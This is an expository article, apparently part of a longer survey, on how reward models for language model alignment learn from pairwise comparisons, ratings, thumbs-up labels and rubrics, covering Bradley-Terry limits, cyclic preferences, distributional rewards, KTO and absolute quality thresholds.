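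The comparisons alone often can't reveal the groups either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, if half of people rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, or if everyone answers by tossing a coin. Recording who made each comparison would help, because matching a person's choice between A and B with their choice between B and C could show which orders people hold.

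### Preferences that go in a circle

A group's majority preferences can be circular even if no individual's are. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. One person can also have circular preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, someone might choose the shorter answer unless the longer one is noticeably more accurate. If each extra paragraph adds a little accuracy, they could prefer a short answer to a medium one and the medium one to a long one, but the long one to the short one.

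If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, no set of scores can represent all three preferences, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If every pair is equally common, A, B and C each win half of their comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset compares A with B three times as often as either other pair, A scores about 0.4 above B, with C halfway between, so A scores above C even though C beats A two thirds of the time.

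Feng and colleagues' estimator can't detect the cycle because it doesn't take into account which winner was compared with which loser. Each of the three examples wins as often as it loses, so a flexible classifier labels all of them positive if π+ is above one half and none if it is below. Chen and colleagues' expectation-maximisation method uses the pairing. Its rule that a negative can't beat a positive can hold around the whole cycle only if all three examples have the same label.

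Evidence of circular preferences is clearer for games than for chatbot responses. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, studied professional StarCraft II matches. In their best predictive model, more than 70% of triplets of players broke the rule that anyone should find it easier to beat a lower-ranked player than a higher-ranked one. A triplet can break this rule without forming a complete cycle.

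*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found similar violations in language models' choices, beyond what random variation could explain. This matters because developers also use language models to label preference data. The paper tested whether, when A is favoured over B and B over C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The egg example contains no cycle but still fails this test, because everyone prefers B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. A failure can therefore mean that the data mix several consistent orders.

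### Remedies and how well they work

One remedy is to give uncertain comparisons less weight. Afzali and colleagues, whose small language model labelled pairs for a larger one, went on to keep all the pairs instead of only those with the widest score gaps. They gave each pair the weight

2 × [σ(gap between its two scores) − ½].

A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Larger models were trained on these labels with DPO, then evaluated by how often another reward model scored them above the starting model.

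| Larger model, average over three datasets | Human labels | Small model's labels, unweighted | Small model's labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

These results again come from single runs, and the gains are small for the Qwen model. The weights also come from the small model's confidence, not from the annotators'. In the egg example, with every pair equally common, a small Bradley-Terry model would label B the winner over A with a weight of 0.15, and the larger model's training data would not record that 60 people preferred A.

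Encouraging a model to make confident predictions can also fail on new data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tested a related method that does this with the larger model. In one case, the larger model did well on the safety dataset it was trained on but slightly worse than its smaller teacher on another.

A different remedy keeps the disagreement by giving each response a distribution of rewards. In one version, response a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation s_a, and beats b with probability

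Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. A response that some people love and others hate gets a large standard deviation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a broader family of models with distributions of rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two such models on comparisons, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels to show which were which. They then used reward models to choose between safe and harmful responses to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A cautious developer can judge each response by the low end of its score distribution, here the 1st percentile, instead of the mean.

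| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| mean and standard deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| mean and standard deviation, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| probabilities for a set of reward levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| probabilities for a set of reward levels, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

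The improvement comes from the caution, since both models did worse than a single-score model when judged by their means. The distributions also showed that the combined data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in reward on the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

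Real disagreements between annotators are harder to detect. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models could tell disputed pairs from pairs people agreed on. Bradley-Terry models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, even when trained on every annotation instead of the majority's choice. The best distributional models reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. A version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method reached 0.55 and 0.57, and it was much worse at predicting which response people preferred.

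Replacing people with language models doesn't settle the disputes. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. But *Diverging Preferences* found that a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed.

For cycles, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each response's score with a list of numbers. In the simplest case, response 1 has the pair (x₁, y₁), response 2 has (x₂, y₂), and the log-odds that the first beats the second are

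x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. If we draw each response's pair of numbers (x, y) as an arrow from the origin, three responses whose arrows have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Setting every y to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, with x as the reward. Longer lists of numbers for each response can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of responses.

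This model was nearly perfect on cyclic datasets that the researchers built themselves, while Bradley-Terry models did about as well as guessing. It also consistently beat them on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) develops the idea by separating preferences into a part that follows an order and a circular part.

A model that allows cycles may not identify a single best response. Some researchers therefore train the language model as a player in a game, looking for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half of the time. With the three equal groups above, that means giving each of A, B and C a third of the time. With the original two groups, it means always giving A, which the majority prefers, whereas the compromise won under the Borda count.

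### Why Bradley-Terry often predicts well anyway

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and people's votes between chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. Yet Elo ratings, which adjust Bradley-Terry scores after each game, often predicted the next result at least as well as models that allow cycles.

| Average loss (lower is better) | Games per player | Elo | Four numbers per player | Separate win rate for each pair |
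|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju, a board game | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbots | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone, a card game | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

A flexible model has more parameters to estimate, so it makes larger random errors when each player has few games. Tang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. The Bradley-Terry model was wrong, but its error mattered less than the extra random error in the flexible models. With enough games, as in Hearthstone, the flexible models did better.

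The chatbots had plenty of comparisons, so the nearly equal losses suggest that cycles between whole chatbots are weak. The losses are weaker evidence about individual responses, because averaging over thousands of prompts can hide cycles and disputes about particular responses. Tang and colleagues also warn that, even without cycles, Elo can rank players inconsistently when some pairs meet more often than others.

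A model can also predict well on average and still rank the wrong option first. If every pair in the egg example is equally common, the Bradley-Terry model's choices match 67% of people's answers, while the best possible predictions would match 73%. The whole difference comes from ranking B above A, and that ranking determines what the language model learns to produce.

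## When does a reward model need an absolute standard?

A reward model needs an absolute standard when a system has to decide whether to use a response at all. A model trained on comparisons can predict which of two responses people would prefer, but not whether either is acceptable. Its scores have no fixed zero, so the highest-scoring response may only be the best of several bad ones.

### When the best response may be bad

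Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, and it writes 16 responses that all comply. Best-of-16 sampling picks one of them, even though the chatbot should refuse. A reward model can learn from comparisons to prefer refusals, but when picking a response, this helps only if at least one of the 16 is a refusal.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes abstention as an alternative in the training data. It covers 100 legal questions, each with six versions of the retrieved material. The absolute standard comes from a label on each question and its material, which records whether an answer is possible. A response that abstains ranks above any attempt to answer when the material can't support an answer, and below an attempt when it can. The 3,600 comparisons produced 1,220 usable pairs.

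Filtering training data also requires a cut-off. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025), for example, keeps a winning response only if its quality score is at least 0.85. A fixed cut-off makes little sense for Bradley-Terry scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that one of their Bradley-Terry models scored benchmark responses from −33.5 to 2.65. They say such models can be used to filter only by relative score, for instance by keeping the best of ten responses to each prompt. This method still keeps a bad response when all ten are bad.

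The absolute quality of the responses may matter less in DPO, which learns from differences within pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained each of two language models separately on 2,000 pairs of good responses and 2,000 pairs of bad ones. The good pairs gave a slightly higher length-controlled win rate for one model (4.2% against 3.3%) and a slightly lower one for the other (2.7% against 2.9%). But both responses in each pair had the same quality score, so the models could not learn much from either set about what makes a response better.

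### Letting people reject both responses

The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could answer that neither response was valid, but the researchers left those answers out of the data. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train on such rejections instead. They give the option of rejecting everything a reward of zero. With two responses, the probability that a person picks the first is

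e^(R₁) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

and the probability that they reject both is 1 divided by the same sum. The two egg responses from earlier had scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Lowering both by 3 leaves the preference between them unchanged but makes rejection much more common:

| Rewards | Picks the first | Picks the second | Rejects both | First's share of the picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 60% | 22% | 18% | 73% |
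| −1.8 and −2.8 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 73% |

Ordinary comparisons record only the last column. The rejections fix the zero point for each prompt, so a response with a positive reward counts as acceptable. The standard can vary between prompts, since people may tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't accept in a factual answer.

As with a classifier, the mix of examples affects the cut-off. If rejections are common, a trainer might discard half of them to balance the data. By Rho and Lee's formula, this would raise every reward by ln 2, about 0.69, so some unacceptable responses would pass.

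A test of the method used film reviews written by a small language model, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. Positive reviews counted as acceptable. Scoring more candidates gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the unacceptable reviews it selected and accepted rose from 104 to 210, even though average quality improved.

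Their remedy is to generate 16 reviews, stop if the best one scores above 0.60, and otherwise generate 16 more and require a score above 0.75. If no review passes, the system can abstain. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63. The relative drop is more trustworthy than the counts, because 210 false acceptances at the reported 88% precision for ordinary best-of-32 would imply 1,750 accepted reviews, and there were only 1,000 test prompts.

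### Asking how much better

Graded comparisons don't necessarily give a reward model an absolute standard. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on ratings that range from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model learns cut-offs for the difference between two rewards, which separate strong preferences from weak ones whether the responses are good or bad. If "better" covers differences from 1.5 to 3, for example, rewards of 6 and 4 fall in that range, and so do −6 and −8.

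The method predicted the strength of a preference to within one level for 72.5% of test pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best earlier method, which had cut-offs fitted after training. The gains in choosing the better response were less consistent. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, their main version outperformed the earlier methods on average, but it beat the best of them in only 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark.

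Pairwise comparisons also don't record how much better one response is than the other, so correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice each count as one win. For this reason, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, no algorithm using only such wins can always find the language model that its developer would most prefer. They therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons.

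Valuing improvements in money makes them comparable across prompts, but each dollar value still measures only the difference between two responses. An improvement worth $5 can turn a terrible response into one that is still bad.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a point label for a single response. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, trains a language model directly on such labels. Its implicit reward is the same as DPO's, but without the factor β:

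r = ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The loss for each response is

thumbs up: λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

thumbs down: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))].

The two λs set the weight of each kind of label, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z₀ is the threshold. Training pushes the rewards of approved responses above it and those of disapproved responses below it.

In theory, z₀ is the average of r over the current model's own responses. Generating those responses would be slow, so the trainer matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

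Suppose β is 0.1, λ_D is 1, the threshold z₀ is 2, and an approved response has a reward r of 5. Its loss is 1 − σ(0.3), or 0.43. If training raises both r and z₀ by 3, the loss stays at 0.43, so a change that affects the model's other responses equally doesn't lower the loss. The threshold therefore shifts as the model changes, and the human labels determine which responses should be above it.

The loss changes fastest when r is close to z₀ and hardly at all when r is far from it. This limits the damage from mislabelled responses, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the model may also ignore difficult examples it needs to learn from.

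KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on school mathematics problems, it scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. It still scored 50.0% when the researchers kept only one response from each pair, and 49.5% when they removed z₀. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved responses and gave the rest more weight.

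These results don't show that KTO learned what people find acceptable, because the researchers created most of the labels from preference data. They labeled winners desirable and losers undesirable, which they describe as a naive assumption. If both responses in a pair were bad, one of them was still labeled desirable.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use ordinary classification loss instead. Their reward is β times KTO's r, and they treat its distance from a threshold δ as the log-odds of a thumbs-up:

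thumbs up: −ln σ(r − δ)

thumbs down: −ln σ(δ − r).

For a winner and a loser, the sum of these losses is always greater than the DPO loss. To see why, write a for the winner's reward minus δ and b for δ minus the loser's reward. The classification loss is the logarithm of

(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b),

while the DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms alone. Lowering the classification loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the DPO loss.

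δ determines how close the classification loss is to the DPO loss. If the winner's reward is 6 and the loser's is 5, the DPO loss is 0.31, while the classification loss is 5.01 with δ at 0 and 0.95 with δ at 5.5. Jung and colleagues set δ halfway between the average rewards of approved and disapproved responses. On paired data, the classifier then performed about as well as DPO, while fixing δ at 0 gave worse results. The midpoint makes the two losses similar, but it isn't necessarily where people would put the line between good and bad responses.

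A classifier trained on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may also learn to recognise the topic of a response, a problem that pairs avoid. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most approved responses will be about writing and most disapproved ones about code. To correct for this, Jung and colleagues weight each disapproved response by the odds that its prompt came from the approved set. If 20% of the responses to a kind of coding prompt have a thumbs-up, each disapproved response to that kind of prompt gets a weight of 0.25.

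### Ratings

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tests fairly directly whether ratings train better reward models than comparisons do. For each prompt, annotators rated two responses on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, then said which response was better and by how much. Removing unclear cases left 7,118 pairs. The researchers trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter language model on each kind of judgment and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known winners.

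| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, winners only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| ratings first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| the same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated | 94.1% |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally useful once the comparisons included the strength of the preference, and combining them worked best. They contain somewhat different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. But the annotators rated both responses just before comparing them, so the ratings and preferences weren't independent. RewardBench also tests only the order of two responses, so it doesn't measure whether the scores have a meaningful scale. Wang and colleagues found that the rating model's scores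 usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful.

Ratings did much better in the later comparison across many base models, but that comparison also used HelpSteer2, so it doesn't show whether the advantage extends to other data.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model on pairwise comparisons but has it score each response on a fixed scale. The model assigns probabilities to whole-number scores from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that the language model already gives to those digits. Training raises the probability that the winner's score exceeds the loser's. If the winner scores 8 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, and the loser is equally likely to score 7 or 5, the winner's score is higher with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

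Comparisons alone don't determine whether a winning response deserves a 9 or a 3. The researchers therefore added labels to some responses, training the model to score bad ones in the range 1–3, normal ones 4–6 and good ones 7–9. Even without these labels, the model generally scored 100 clearly good responses above 5 and 100 clearly bad ones below 5, probably because the language model already associates higher numbers with better quality. With the labels, the scores moved into the intended ranges, and the calibration error fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

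The labels didn't always improve the ranking. Adding them to the 32-billion-parameter model's training raised its accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect errors in the labels for general data, which came from an AI system with only simple human correction. On more carefully labeled role-play data, a smaller model's top choice among several responses was good 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% without the labels and 51.2% for Bradley-Terry.

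### Learning a threshold from pairs

Developers often have only a few comparisons but many unpaired responses with no ratings. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use the comparisons to learn a reward threshold, then label each unpaired response as good if it scores above the threshold and bad if below. They train the language model on both sets, gradually giving more weight to the unpaired responses.

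Their theorem says that a threshold separating every winner from every loser exists with probability at least 1 − α, if the average rewards of the two groups are far enough apart. Write n for the number of pairs, σ_l and σ_w for the spreads of the losers' and winners' rewards, and t₁ and t₂ for the distances from the threshold to the two averages. The condition is

n [e^(−t₁²/(2σ_l²)) + e^(−t₂²/(2σ_w²))] ≤ α.

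With 611 pairs, equal spreads and α = 0.05, the theorem requires the averages to be about nine standard deviations apart. With 6,113 pairs, they must be about ten apart, because the threshold has more responses to separate. Real rewards overlap far more than this, so the theorem offers little assurance about the labels.

The practical method allows for overlap. It estimates how the rewards of winners and losers are distributed, then chooses the threshold δ that minimises

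π+ × (share of winners below δ) + π- × (share of losers above δ).

This is the same problem as choosing the classifier's threshold, and the best threshold depends on the class prior, π+. If the winners' and losers' rewards are normally distributed around 2 and 0 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 1 when π+ is 0.5 but −0.1 when π+ is 0.9. Lee and colleagues assume that π+ is 0.5 rather than estimating it.

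The formula also treats winners as positives and losers as negatives. If every pair contained two correct answers, one clearer than the other, the method would label many of the less clear ones bad, and if every pair contained two wrong answers, it would label the better ones good. The threshold separates responses that resemble the winners in a particular dataset from those that don't, which can be very different from separating acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

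The method can still help train a language model. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses, a version of Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. For Llama 3 8B, the method had no clear advantage with 611 pairs, but with 6,113 pairs it led 20.7% to 16.7%.

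Changing the assumed prior from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 lowered Mistral's win rate from 30.0% to about 26% in the larger setting. This suggests that a rough threshold can be good enough for training, but the individual labels could still have been wrong. In a toy experiment, reversing half of the comparisons should have removed any information about which response was better, yet with ten pairs the method still got 75.7% of test comparisons right. Some of its accuracy may therefore have come from the starting model or from chance.

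### Rules, tests and rubrics

A developer can also keep the standard separate from the preferences. In an early example, the 2022 chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind trained one model on people's preferences between responses and another on their judgements of whether a response broke a particular rule, such as a ban on threats. The second model can flag every candidate response, even one that people like for its style.

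For some tasks, a computer can supply the pass-or-fail label. *Step-KTO* (2025) checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer, and uses the result in place of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same kind of loss to code, with feedback from running it. Such checks can reject every response to a prompt, which comparisons can't do. But they give clumsy and elegant solutions the same label if both pass, and they measure only what they were written to test. Qwen3 and GLM-5 use reward models alongside such checks.

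Written rubrics provide an explicit standard for tasks without a single correct answer. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model a principle in ordinary language, such as a request for concise answers without jargon, along with the prompt and several responses. The model reasons about how well each response follows the principle, then scores and ranks them. The principle makes the basis for the ranking explicit, whereas an ordinary preference dataset often doesn't record why one response won. A developer can also change the principle without collecting new comparisons.

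A rubric defines what the score should measure, but someone still has to choose the passing score. Yu and colleagues test their model mainly on rankings. Four language models produced the benchmark's reference scores and rankings, and people checked the rankings. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that the model can rank responses by a new principle than that a score of 4 out of 5 means the same thing on every prompt. To use such a score as a cut-off, a developer would need to check it against human pass-or-fail judgements on the kind of prompts the system will receive.
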